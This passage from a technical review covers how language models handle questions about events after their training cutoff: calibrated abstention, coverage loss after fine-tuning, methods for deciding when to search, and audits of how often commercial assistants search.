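A later version of the paper tests ExAUL on GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 8B, using a smaller OpenAI model to simulate the users. The questions are a mix of TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a harder collection of real Google searches. Each run had 60,000 questions and a target of 10%.

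| Share of harder questions | Selective risk, GPT-5.4 | Selective risk, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.0% | 8.2% |
| 40% | 8.7% | 9.3% |
| 60% | 10.5% | 10.8% |
| 80% | 13.8% | 13.0% |

Selective risk exceeded the target once the harder questions were in the majority, even after 60,000 rounds of feedback. This is consistent with the proof, which allows an excess that shrinks slowly. The error rates for each type of question are more worrying: in every mixture, about 16% to 21% of answers to the harder questions were wrong, compared with 5% to 7% for TriviaQA. When harder questions made up only a fifth of the total, the system comfortably met its target overall but missed it by a wide margin on those questions. The same could happen with post-cutoff questions when they are a minority.

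User feedback on new events may also be less reliable. Someone who asks who won last night's election may not know the answer, so they might approve a fluent but made-up answer. In the experiments, the feedback came from a model that had the reference answer, and its judgments matched people's about 92% of the time on a sample of about 4,300 responses.

### Sixteen transfers between datasets

Kotte tested systems that were calibrated on one dataset and then moved to a much harder one. Four of the 16 tests moved from TriviaQA to Natural Questions. The other 12, which involved finding names in text, moved from news articles to social media or Wikipedia. The target for selective risk was 10% in every test.

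A fixed threshold missed the target in 14 of the 16 tests, and so did an adaptive threshold with each of seven step sizes. In the few tests where either method met the target, the model abstained on everything or nearly everything. The table shows the four tests that used questions.

| Model | Wrong if it answers everything | Minimum abstention | Wrong among answers, fixed threshold | Wrong among answers, adaptive threshold | Abstained, adaptive threshold |
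|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84% | 82% | 56% | 77% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81% | 79% | 52% | 79% | 17% |
| Ministral 8B | 79% | 77% | 39% | 34% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 75% | 72% | 44% | 73% | 8% |

Three of the four adaptive runs could not have succeeded because they abstained far less than the minimum required. Ministral 8B abstained more than the minimum but was still wrong on a third of the questions it answered, because its confidence score ranked its answers poorly.

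These results are weak evidence against Gibbs and Candès's method, because the formula printed in Kotte's paper has the opposite sign. With that sign, a wrong answer lowers the threshold and the model answers more, which would explain why it abstained on 10% or less of inputs in eight of the 16 adaptive runs. A correct version would presumably have abstained more. To meet the target, it would have needed to abstain on at least a third of inputs in the easiest test and 82% in the hardest.

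Kotte also reports a milder "temporal" test, in which a fixed threshold missed its target in 15 of 25 cases and an adaptive one in only 1. This test has little to do with a knowledge cutoff. Kotte calibrated on the first 60% of each dataset, in stored order, and tested on the remaining 40%. One dataset, a news collection released in 2003, was in order of publication. TriviaQA was in order of source document, and MMLU was grouped by subject. All of this data is much older than the models, so the test measured gradual changes of topic within old data.

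### What full feedback adds

A third method, a *monitor*, met the target in all 16 tests. For each possible threshold, it tracks the error rate among all answers that scored above that threshold, including those it withheld. It shows an answer only when the error rate for some threshold, plus a safety margin for chance, is below the target.

Meeting the target this way isn't necessarily useful. The monitor answered 65% to 97% of the inputs in easier tests, but in the 16 transfers the minimum alone rules out rates that high. The monitor also needs *full feedback*, meaning someone has to check the answers it withheld. For questions about recent events, a person or program would have to look up each answer.

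Kotte argues that feedback on shown answers alone can't be enough for a strict guarantee that the error rate among answers so far never goes above the target. A system has to decide whether to answer before it finds out whether the answer is right, so an opponent can wait for its first answer and make that answer wrong. The system's error rate is then 100%, and it could only have avoided this by never answering.

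This is consistent with Lee and colleagues' guarantee, which allows early errors as long as the average error falls later. The proof also depends less on limited feedback than it appears to, since the same opponent could make the first visible answer wrong in a system with full feedback. Kotte's monitor avoids the problem because its guarantee covers an average over all answers above the threshold, including withheld ones.

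A system that gets feedback only on the answers it shows has to give users some answers about a new topic to learn whether it can be trusted on that topic. If it also gets feedback on the answers it withholds, it can learn this without showing users any.

Even with full feedback, the system reacts only after errors occur. Suppose it has 10,000 past answers above a threshold, 5% of them wrong, and users suddenly start asking about an event that the model doesn't know about. The system could show a few hundred wrong answers in a row before the average error rate rose enough to stop it. Tracking errors separately for questions about recent events would let the system react faster, but it would first have to recognise those questions.

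### When the model changes

The guarantee can also fail when the questions stay the same but the model changes, even if only the settings used to run it are different. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight models under 12 configurations, which varied the randomness of the output and whether the weights were stored with less precision to save memory. When the settings changed between calibration and use, the prediction set contained the right answer less often than tests with matching settings had suggested, in some cases by a large margin.

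Fine-tuning has a similar effect, which matters because a developer may fine-tune a model on recent news to make up for an old cutoff. In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) fine-tuned five models on one task after another and kept the original conformal threshold. They measured *coverage*, or how often the prediction set contained the right answer, against a target of 90%. In the most extreme case, Llama 3 8B's coverage fell from 92% to 61% over five tasks, while its accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value. Across the seven series of classification tasks, the models lost an average of 20.6 points of coverage and 5.4 points of accuracy.

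Fine-tuning can make a model much more confident without changing its top answer. This leaves accuracy the same, because accuracy depends only on which answer has the highest probability, but it affects a threshold, which depends on the probabilities themselves. In an analysis of one model, the change in the distribution of scores explained 89% of the variation in lost coverage, while the change in accuracy explained only 18%. A developer who checks only accuracy after an update would therefore miss most of the problem.

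Methods that protect old skills during fine-tuning didn't prevent the loss of coverage. In the hardest series of tasks, Llama 3 8B's coverage fell by 33.1 points with ordinary fine-tuning and by 22.8 with the best of ten protective methods. Recalibration cut the loss to 1.8 points. For this, the researchers kept 200 labelled examples of each task out of training and used them to set a new threshold for that task after every update. With a single threshold for all tasks, the loss was 5.6 points, because such a threshold guarantees only the average coverage across tasks.

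These were mostly classification and multiple-choice tasks, and none of the updates taught the models recent news. But the reason for the failure is general enough that a developer should recalibrate after any update. Recalibrating on the old questions can restore the guarantee only for similar questions. A developer who adds this month's news to a model also needs labelled questions about events that the update left out, and has to replace those questions as later updates cover the events.

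## Methods for deciding when to search

A model with a search tool doesn't have to choose between answering from memory and abstaining. It can look the answer up, which costs time and money but often gives the user what they asked for. The simplest rule compares two costs. The model should search when:

chance that the answer from memory is wrong × harm of a wrong answer > cost of searching

### Why a model should search sooner than it abstains

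Suppose the penalty is 0 points for a right answer from memory, 10 for a wrong answer, 4 for an abstention, because the user gets no answer, and 1 for a search. Suppose also that a search always finds the right answer. The table shows the average penalty for each choice.

| Chance that memory is wrong | Answer from memory | Abstain | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 4 | 1 |
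| 60% | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Without a search tool, the model should abstain when it is less than 60% confident in its answer, but with one, it should search whenever it is less than 90% confident. If a developer reused the abstention threshold as the search trigger, the model would fail to search when its confidence was between 60% and 90%.

Real searches sometimes fail, which raises the threshold for searching. With retrieved passages, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 72.7% of EvoWiki's questions about uncharted facts. If every failed search led to a wrong answer, searching would lose 3.7 points on average, and a search would be worthwhile only if the chance of error without one exceeded 37%. If the model abstained whenever the search failed, the threshold would be about 21%.

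The rule also allows many needless searches. At the 10% threshold, the model searches ten times to prevent one wrong answer. Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025) similarly defend a cautious trigger in *QuCo-RAG*, because an extra search adds a little delay while a missed one can leave a false answer uncorrected. This argument leaves out the harm that a misleading search result can do.

Developers can fairly easily decide how much weight to give the harm of a wrong answer, and might give it much more for drug doses than for film trivia. The chance that the model will answer wrongly is harder to estimate, and methods for deciding when to search differ mainly in the evidence they use to estimate it.

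### The wording of the question

Some triggers look for questions whose answers change. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Active Retrieval for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, built an early version for Llama 2. They trained four small classifiers on the model's activations at the end of the user's message and applied them in order:

1. If the user asks for a search, search.
2. If the request needs no facts, as with a poem, don't search.
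3. If the answer changes over time, search.
4. Otherwise, search only if the model doesn't know the answer.

The time classifier was 99.4% accurate on its own, and the whole sequence was 86.7% accurate on the same kind of question. But Cheng and colleagues trained the time classifier using TAQA for the changing questions and TriviaQA for the stable ones, so it could succeed partly by recognising the style of each collection.

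The 7B version of the system searched for 99.7% of TAQA questions but only 78.5% of those in FreshQA, which it had not seen in training. This suggests that it was worse at deciding when to search on unfamiliar questions, although some of the searches it skipped may have been unnecessary, since FreshQA includes facts that never change. The model answered 59.7% of FreshQA questions correctly when it decided whether to search, compared with 65.4% when it always searched Google and 35.6% when it never searched.

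In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) introduced EverGreenQA, a more realistic training dataset of 4,757 questions, most of them from users of an AI chat assistant. Linguists labelled each question *evergreen* if its answer stays the same and *mutable* if it changes. The researchers fine-tuned a small text classifier on translations of the questions into seven languages. It scored 0.906 on weighted F1, which combines precision and recall for both labels on a scale from 0 to 1. When asked for the label, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.875 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.807. The older time classifier scored 0.50 on the English questions, below the 0.637 they report for random guessing. They blame its training data, since TriviaQA contains questions such as who the current Attorney General for England and Wales is.

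The distinction between evergreen and mutable questions also helps explain when GPT-4o searched. Pletenev and colleagues asked it 200 questions of each kind through its web interface and recorded each search. They compared these decisions with the human labels and with their classifier's predictions. One of the two had a correlation of 0.66 with GPT-4o's searches and the other 0.77, while no measure of uncertainty exceeded 0.36. However, the uncertainty scores came from open models, not GPT-4o, so its own uncertainty could have influenced its searches more than these scores suggest. The study also can't show whether OpenAI trained GPT-4o to look for changing facts or instructed it to.

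The classifier makes many of its errors on questions about recent years. For example, it labelled "Who was recognized as the best actor in 2024?" mutable, although the award is settled. Pletenev and colleagues attribute such errors to the classifier having no information about today's date. If the label triggers a search, this mistake helps a model whose training data ends in 2023 but causes an unnecessary search for one trained on data up to 2026. The classifier's only input is the question, so it gives the same label for both models.

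Even a perfect classifier of evergreen questions would miss many post-cutoff questions, because an answer can be both permanent and new. The answer to "Which AI model did OpenAI put on the European market on 3 September 2026?" will never change, so the correct label is evergreen, but a model trained on data up to August 2025 has to look it up. Pletenev and colleagues also found that their classifier's score, used alone, was close to useless for ranking Llama 3.1 8B's right answers above its wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52 on six question collections. Only about a tenth of those questions had answers that change over time, so most of the model's errors had other causes.

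### The model's own uncertainty

Other triggers use the same confidence scores as abstention. The model can sample several answers and search if they disagree, although producing ten answers can take longer than one search. It can also search when it gives a low probability to the words it is writing. *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lists variants that compare answers across languages or read the model's activations.

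A word's probability depends on how many ways the sentence could continue as well as on whether the claim is true, so a low probability does not always indicate an error. Min and colleagues describe a model that invented the name of a film's director. DRAGIN, a search trigger that combines token-level uncertainty with attention, assigned high uncertainty to "Il", which the model was copying from the question, and low uncertainty to the invented name.

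Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger*, tried to get a cleaner signal from a probe called MeCo. The model answers "Yes" or "No" to whether it needs outside help, then explains briefly, and the probe scores the activations at that first word. In examples used to develop the method, correct "Yes" answers tended to score higher than incorrect ones, and the reverse was true for "No" answers. Li and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each word to catch decisions that were probably wrong.

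The method was tested on 150 questions drawn from recent news, which require a search, and 150 questions about common facts, such as whether the Earth orbits the Sun.

| Basis for the decision | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's "Yes" or "No" | 63% | 84% |
| Probability of "Yes", with a fitted threshold | 75% | 84% |
| MeCo | 76% | 86% |

For Llama, most of the gain came from fitting a threshold to the probability of "Yes", and the probe added only one point. The test was also easy. The two kinds of question differ in subject and wording as well as in date, so a trigger could do well by recognising the style of a news question. The test had no questions about obscure old facts or well-known facts that had recently changed, which are the harder cases.

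Cheng and colleagues found that judging a model's own knowledge was the hardest of their four tasks. Their classifier for this task was 72.6% accurate with the 7B model. Training the entire model instead of a single added layer raised accuracy only to 75.7%.

Uncertainty also correlates only weakly with whether an answer will change. Pletenev and colleagues found correlations of 0.17 to 0.35 across 11 open models. Uncertainty scores therefore miss confident but outdated answers when used to trigger search, just as they do when used to decide whether to abstain.

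### Counts in the training data

Min and colleagues avoid asking the model at all. Their method, QuCo-RAG, counts names in the text that the model learned from, on the assumption that a model knows little about a name it rarely saw. They tested it first on OLMo 2, whose developer publishes the training data. An index of about 4 trillion tokens returns each count within milliseconds. The method makes two checks:

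1. Before the model answers, a small program extracts the names in the question. If they appear fewer than 1,000 times on average, the system searches.
2. After each sentence of the answer, the program extracts pairs of names that the sentence connects, such as a film and its director. If a pair never appears together within 1,000 tokens anywhere in the training data, the system searches and has the model rewrite the sentence.

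On 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, OLMo 2 7B answered 20.1% correctly without searching and 32.7% with QuCo-RAG. The best competing trigger reached 25.3%. Removing QuCo-RAG's first check lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, and removing the second lowered it by 5.1 points.

The advantage was largest for rare names. When the names in a question appeared ten times or fewer, QuCo-RAG improved accuracy by 10 to 17 points over no search, while DRAGIN and FLARE, another trigger based on token probabilities, gave almost no improvement. This is consistent with the evidence that models register unfamiliar names internally. Those experiments looked for a specific pattern in the activations, and token probabilities may be a poor way to detect it.

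The first check can miss a new name when the question also mentions a common one. GPT-6 Astra appears zero times in data that ends in August 2025, so a question about it alone would trigger a search. But if a user asks whether GPT-6 Astra accepts more text than Claude, and "Claude" appears a million times, the average is 500,000 and the check doesn't trigger a search. Using the lowest count instead of the average would fix this case but would also cause more needless searches.

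Exact matching causes errors in the other direction. The index treats "NYC" and "New York City" as different names, so a true statement can fail the second check. Two names can also appear together in text that doesn't support the claim, or that supports a claim that is no longer true. A model that names last year's champion as the current one would pass, because thousands of articles connect that person with the title.

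Min and colleagues list the age of the index as a limitation and recommend updating it. A newer index would help a system verify claims about recent events, but it could make the search trigger less reliable. If the index included text from autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra would appear often and pass the first check, even though the model's training data did not cover it. To detect gaps in a model's knowledge, the trigger needs an index that ends at the same date as the model's training data.

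Checking a model's training data to decide when to search is difficult if its developers keep that data private. Min and colleagues used OLMo 2's data as a substitute and still improved GPT-5-chat's accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA from 50.1% without searching to 59.7%. The substitute works because large training collections overlap, but they overlap least on recent events. OLMo 2's data ends in December 2023, so anything that became known in 2024 would trigger a search even if GPT-5's training data covered it.

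### Rewarding correct answers and penalising searches

Reinforcement learning can train a model to decide when to search. During training, the model can search at any point. The difficulty is choosing a reward that discourages only needless searches.

If the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, the model learns to search for nearly everything. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that attempts without a search had almost disappeared after 50 training steps. By the end of training, about half of the searches came after the model already had enough evidence.

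An obvious correction is to charge a little for each search. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSearch*, tested this reward:

reward = 1 − 0.05 × number of searches, if the answer is right; otherwise 0

This penalty is mild in theory, because if one search always found the answer, searching would raise the expected reward whenever the chance of an error from memory was above 5%. In practice, the models stopped making many searches they needed, probably because avoiding searches is easier to learn than telling which questions require one. Tang and colleagues had a worse result with a fixed penalty, as searches fell sharply and training collapsed at around step 250. *R1-Searcher++* (2025) uses a related reward that favours correct attempts with fewer searches over other correct attempts at the same question.

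Lin and colleagues' method, AdaSearch, uses a separate training stage to teach the model when to search. The model first learns to answer questions with and without a search engine. The researchers then have it answer each training question several times from memory, and they label the question answerable from memory if at least half the answers are right. In the second stage, the model learns to predict that label before it answers.

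The table reports results for two small models, averaged over seven question collections. The last column shows how often the model was right when it chose not to search.

| Model | Reward or method | Right answers overall | Right when it skipped the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | Correct answers only | 38.1% | Almost never skipped |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Charge per search | 33.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | AdaSearch | 36.0% | 45.1% |
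| Llama 3.2 3B | Correct answers only | 40.7% | Almost never skipped |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Charge per search | 36.2% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AdaSearch | 39.0% | 53.0% |

AdaSearch made 34% to 38% fewer searches than the version rewarded only for correct answers, and its accuracy was about two points lower. But when it relied on memory, it was wrong about half the time. With the numbers in the earlier example, a model should skip a search only when the chance of error is below 10%. Part of the problem is that memory is labeled sufficient even when as many as half of the sampled answers are wrong. When Lin and colleagues required more of the sampled answers to be correct, the model searched more and its accuracy rose.

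Tang and colleagues make the penalty depend on the question. During training, the model attempts each question several times without search and several times with it.

| Results of the attempts | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Enough are right without search | Every search |
| None are right without search, some are right with it | Only searches beyond the fewest used in any correct attempt |
| Anything else | None |

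The method repeats this test throughout training because the model's knowledge changes. In one run, the share of questions it could answer without search rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. The penalty applies only to fully correct answers, and only after the model has learned to use search well. With Qwen2.5 7B, the method reached 48.7% accuracy with 0.97 searches per question, compared with 49.8% accuracy and 2.19 searches for the most accurate alternative.

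### Whether the training includes anything new

These methods teach a model to recognize which old facts it has learned. Lin and colleagues trained models from 2024 with a search engine that covers a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. No search during training could return anything newer than the model's training data, so training could never reward the model for discovering that the world had changed. The seven collections used to test both AdaSearch and SAAS also predate the models.

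A model trained this way may still search for new entities. It learns to search when it can't recall an answer, and a name it has never seen should produce the same internal signal as an obscure old one. *MMSearch-R1* (2025) trained a model to answer questions about images. After training, the model got more questions right without searching, and the paper concludes that it reserves search for new or obscure subjects. That result shows better use of memory, but it isn't a separate measure of how the model handles new subjects.

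New facts about familiar entities are a greater concern. Some old question collections still list outdated answers as correct. Pletenev and colleagues cite a question in Natural Questions about where the next Winter Olympics will take place, for which the reference answer is Beijing. A model that answered Beijing from memory would get the full reward, while one that searched a current website in 2025 and answered Milan would have got none. Training on such questions teaches a model to rely on its memory when it should search.

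A developer could correct this by adding questions about events after the model's cutoff, with a live search engine and up-to-date reference answers. The most useful questions would be those the model confidently gives an old answer to. The model would then fail without search and succeed with it, so SAAS would not penalise the first necessary search. Neither Tang and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues report such an experiment.

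### Calibrating memory, retrieval and abstention together

None of these triggers limits how often the final answers are wrong. Jia, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *BalanceRAG*, extend conformal-style calibration to a system with three choices. The method works with any uncertainty score and uses two thresholds:

1. The model answers from memory. If its uncertainty is at or below the memory threshold, the system shows the answer.
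2. Otherwise, the system retrieves documents and the model answers again. If its new uncertainty is at or below the retrieval threshold, the system shows that answer.
3. Otherwise, the system abstains.

To choose the thresholds, Jia and colleagues try a grid of pairs on labelled questions. For each pair, they count the answers shown and the errors among them, then calculate how likely so few errors would be if the true selective risk were at the target. They certify a pair if this probability is small enough. For example, if the target is 10% and a pair gives 3 errors in 100 answers, the probability is about 0.8%.

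Because the method tests many pairs, it limits the total probability of a false certification, for example to 10%. It first uses this error allowance to test one promising pair. If that pair passes, the method reuses the allowance to test neighbouring pairs that let the system answer more questions. It then picks the certified pair that lets the system answer the most. With a 10% limit, the true selective risk is at or below the target with 90% probability.

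The developer can also cap the share of questions that go to retrieval. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA with a 15% target for selective risk.

| System | Answered from memory | Answered after retrieval | Abstained | Wrong among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 81.2% | – | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BalanceRAG | 59.4% | 40.2% | 0.4% | 14.0% |
| BalanceRAG, retrieval capped at 20% | 77.5% | 17.0% | 5.5% | 13.6% |

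Retrieval replaced nearly all the abstentions without raising the error rate. The benefit of keeping memory depends on how much the model knows. On Natural Questions, with the same model and target, the combined system answered 709 questions correctly, compared with 734 when retrieving for every question and 158 from memory alone. For questions about last week's news, memory should contribute even less.

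The guarantee assumes that the calibration questions and users' questions come from the same distribution. Jia and colleagues say that developers may need to recalibrate if the questions, the document collection or the model changes substantially. Newer questions break this assumption, as they do for a single abstention threshold, but the damage depends on whether the system retrieves documents. If the model is uncertain about a new entity, the system retrieves, and with current documents the question may then resemble an older one that also needed retrieval. If the model is confident in an outdated answer, the system shows that answer without retrieving anything. The guarantee also covers an average, so accurate answers from retrieval can offset a high error rate among answers from memory.

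Zhou and colleagues calibrate the later decision of when to stop searching. After each round, their system samples several answers and stops if they agree closely enough. It then returns a set of possible answers, which can include "Can't Answer". Calibration guarantees that, at a chosen rate, this set contains the right answer if any sample found it and "Can't Answer" if none did. This guarantee relies on the calibration questions resembling later ones, so it has the same weakness when questions become newer.

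### One undated question through every trigger

Suppose a user asks in December 2026 how many tokens GPT-6 Astra can take in at once, and the model's training data ends in August 2025. The table gives the likely result for each trigger, inferred from how the trigger works because nobody has published this test. For contrast, the last column covers a question about a familiar entity where the answer has changed, namely which Claude model Anthropic advises developers to start with.

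| Trigger | GPT-6 Astra's context window | Anthropic's recommended model |
|---|---|---|
| Time classifier (Cheng and colleagues) | Probably no search, because specifications look stable | Possibly a search |
| Evergreen classifier (Pletenev and colleagues) | Probably no search, for the same reason | Probably a search |
| Agreement among samples | Search, if the invented numbers differ | No search |
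| Token probabilities | Search, if the number has low probability | No search |
| MeCo | Probably a search, if the model notices the unfamiliar name | Uncertain |
| QuCo-RAG | Search, because the name's count is zero | No search |
| Reinforcement learning on old facts | Probably a search | Probably no search |
| BalanceRAG | Search, if its uncertainty score is high | No search |

QuCo-RAG is the only method almost certain to search for GPT-6 Astra, and only if its index is no newer than the model's training data. Uncertainty-based triggers can fail if the model gives GPT-5's context window in every sample, because the samples then agree. Classifiers that read the wording, by contrast, are more likely to trigger a search for the changed recommendation than for the new product.

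A system could search whenever any one of several triggers fires. Cheng and colleagues' sequence partly does this, because it still checks the model's knowledge when a question looks stable. Commercial assistants can also follow written rules about when to search.

Searching when either of two triggers fires leads to more needless searches than using one trigger alone. If two independent triggers each flag 20% of older questions by mistake, together they flag 36%. In a set of 1,000 questions, 950 of them old, the second trigger adds 152 needless searches. Using the point values from the earlier example, each search that prevents a wrong answer saves 9 points and each needless search loses 1. The second trigger is therefore worth adding if, among the 50 new questions, it catches at least 17 that the first trigger would have missed and the model would have answered wrongly.

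## How reliably deployed assistants search for new facts

Developers of commercial assistants publish little about how their products decide when to search, so outsiders have to ask the assistants questions and count the searches. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested five products this way, using questions about new and old facts. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models on one set of 1,000 requests from real users.

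### Questions from two days of news

Pathirage and Srijomkwan used a language model to write 400 multiple-choice questions. Half are about facts in news articles from 17 and 18 November 2025, such as which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in Delhi. The researchers believe the training data of all five models ended before those dates. The other half are about common knowledge, such as which treaty regulates the trade in conventional arms. Every question has four possible answers and a fifth option, "Not enough information to answer". Each product answered every question once with its developer's search tool and once without.

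The table shows results with the search tool. The last three columns cover the new questions for which the product didn't search, as shares of all new questions.

| Product | Searched, common knowledge | Searched, new facts | No search, right | No search, abstained | No search, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1% | 91.5% | 5.5% | 2% | 1% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 1% | 90% | 5.5% | 3.5% | 1% |
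| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11% | 63.9% | 6.7% | 29.4% | 0% |
| Mistral Small | 0% | 20.4% | 22.0% | 47.1% | 10.5% |

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for at least 90% of the new facts and on only two of the 200 common-knowledge questions. Each gave a wrong answer without searching on two of the 200 new questions. Both abstained on another 12% after searching, probably in part because of faulty questions. Some refer to "the article" without naming it, and one about the television series *Landman* relies on a false statement that 18 November 2025, a Tuesday, was a Sunday.

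The table omits the fifth product, Gemini 2.5 Flash, because the researchers' program recorded a search for every one of its responses, whether or not one took place. For the other four products, the researchers checked the program's search detection only by reading its code. The figures for Claude 3.5 Haiku are especially doubtful. It abstained after 79 of its 124 recorded searches on new questions, and in 31 of those abstentions it gave a reason that mentioned a "future" or "fictional" date. This resembles Gemini 3's refusal to accept the year 2025, but Claude's search results may never have reached the final answer, because the program cut its output off at 100 tokens and used a second request to turn it into a choice.

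### Abstaining instead of searching

Mistral Small was the most accurate when it searched, answering 38 of 39 questions correctly. But it didn't search on 152 of the 191 new questions with valid results. It abstained on 90 of those, answered 42 correctly and got 20 wrong.

The results without a search tool suggest the tool hardly changed how Mistral responded. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published accuracy and the number of questions each product attempted.

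| Product, without search | Abstained on new facts | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 77% | 19% | 5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 70% | 24% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 32% | 9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 50% | 37% | 14% |
| Mistral Small | 43% | 39% | 18% |

None of the products abstained on more than 0.5% of the common-knowledge questions, so all five responded very differently to the two sets. With a search tool, GPT-5 mini's abstentions on new facts fell from 50% to 14%, and its correct answers rose from 37% to 83%. Mistral abstained on 43% of new facts without the tool and 47% with it. It may have detected many gaps in its knowledge without searching to fill them, although frequent abstention on new questions can also reflect unfamiliar subjects or difficult answer options.

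The instructions may have contributed to Mistral's behaviour. Its prompt included instructions to answer "based on your knowledge" and to search only for current information or "obscure facts you do not know". Because of a programming error, GPT-5 mini received neither instruction. Grok received both, plus an irrelevant sentence about invoices, and still searched for 90% of the new facts. The instructions therefore can't fully explain Mistral's behaviour, but the difference in prompts makes the comparison with GPT-5 mini unfair.

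The study's summary score treats abstaining and inventing as equally bad when a search tool is available. In its simpler version, which ignores the products' stated reasons, the score is:

score = (right answers after a search − wrong answers and abstentions without a search) ÷ number of new questions

GPT-5 mini scores 0.74, Grok 0.73 and Mistral −0.38. If abstentions counted as neutral, Mistral's score would rise to 0.09. That may better reflect the harm done, since a user who gets an abstention can still look the answer up, but the original score better reflects how well the product used its tool.

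### Questions without a temporal cue

Of the 200 new questions, 117 contain an explicit time cue, such as "2025", "November" or "latest". Only one of the common-knowledge questions does. A product could therefore do well by searching whenever a question contains such a cue.

| Product | Searched, new questions with a cue | Searched, new questions without a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98% | 82% |
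| Grok 4 Fast | 99% | 77% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62% | 66% |
| Mistral Small | 34% | 2% |

Nearly all the searches that GPT-5 mini and Grok missed were for questions without a cue. Both still searched for most of those questions, so something other than an explicit date must also have triggered searches, possibly an unfamiliar name or a type of fact that changes often, such as a share price. Pathirage and Srijomkwan didn't separate these possibilities.

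The 82% and 77% may also be too high for questions in ordinary conversation, because the researchers looked for cues only in the question and not in the answer options. For example, one question counted as having no cue asks on what date Monster Beverage's share price peaked "in the past year". All four answer options are dates in 2025, which could have prompted a product to search.

The comparison also uses different questions in each group, and the questions with cues may have been more obviously about news in other ways. A cleaner test would ask the same question with and without its date.

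### What the rates mean for 1,000 questions

Suppose users ask 1,000 questions without temporal cues, 100 of them about new facts, and the product searches as often as GPT-5 mini does, for 82% of questions about new facts and 1% of questions about older ones.

| | Searched | Not searched | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions | 82 | 18 | 100 |
| Older questions | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| All questions | 91 | 909 | 1,000 |

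The product makes 82 of the 100 needed searches and 9 needless ones, so about 90% of its searches are for new facts. If only 10 of the 1,000 questions were new, it would make about 8 needed searches and 10 needless ones.

The rates come from small samples. Without a cue, GPT-5 mini searched on 68 of 83 new questions, so the true rate could plausibly be roughly 72% to 89%, or 11 to 28 missed searches. With two searches in 200 common-knowledge questions, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3.6%, or 32 needless searches.

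The effect of a missed search depends on what the product does next. In the study, GPT-5 mini did not search when asked 17 new questions. It answered 11 correctly and 2 incorrectly, and abstained on 4. At the same rates, the 18 missed searches would lead to about two wrong answers.

But those right answers depend heavily on the multiple-choice format. Without a search tool, the products were right on 69% to 79% of the new questions they attempted, compared with 25% for random guessing. The question about precious metals, for example, gives a price typical of gold. Ordinary questions to an assistant come without a list of options. If the product invented an answer without the options wherever it had picked the right one, the 18 missed searches would lead to about 14 wrong answers.

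On the point scale used earlier to compare searching with answering from memory, each of those 14 errors would lose 9 more points than a search, or 126 in total. The 9 needless searches would lose 9 points in total. A developer who accepted that scale should make the product search more often, even if that leads to many more needless searches.

The 1% search rate for older questions should also be read with caution, because these questions are a very easy test of whether products avoid unnecessary searches. They covered common knowledge, and the products answered at least 98.5% of them correctly without searching. The study has no questions about obscure older subjects, which a product should also look up, and no separate group of questions about familiar entities whose facts have changed.

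### The same 1,000 prompts on four models

Amani and colleagues, led from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, began with conversations that 613 people had donated from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The share of exchanges in which the assistant searched ranged from 2.6% for Claude to 6.1% for ChatGPT, and it rose over time on all four platforms. The assistants searched often for questions about travel, weather and shopping, but rarely for programming and mathematics. ChatGPT searched more often for travel questions than for health questions, even though medical advice can also go out of date.

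These figures can't be used to compare the assistants, because their users ask for different things. The researchers therefore took the opening messages of 1,000 ChatGPT conversations, excluding any with personal information, and sent them to four models through their developers' APIs. They chose 500 messages for which ChatGPT had searched and 500 for which it had not.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Prompts for which it searched, out of 1,000 |
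|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | March | 140 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | April | 584 |
| Grok-4.3 | May | 766 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February | 825 |

Claude searched almost six times as often as GPT-5.3-chat. GPT-5.3-chat made 140 searches, so it skipped at least 360 of the 500 prompts that had originally led ChatGPT to search. The original conversations came from a consumer app and often from older models, so the different setting may explain some of this change.

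The counts don't show which model made better decisions, because nobody labelled the prompts as old or new. GPT-5.3-chat could have skipped hundreds of necessary searches, Claude could have made hundreds of needless ones, or both.

### Whether the searches improved the answers

Amani and colleagues judged the decisions indirectly by rerunning the prompts for which each model had searched, this time with search turned off. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, then scored every response from 1 to 5 for factuality, completeness and relevance. Each cell shows the average score with search on, then with search off.

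| Model | Factuality | Completeness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 3.50 / 2.81 | 3.52 / 2.56 | 4.06 / 3.26 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 3.13 / 2.50 | 3.50 / 2.91 | 3.74 / 3.48 |
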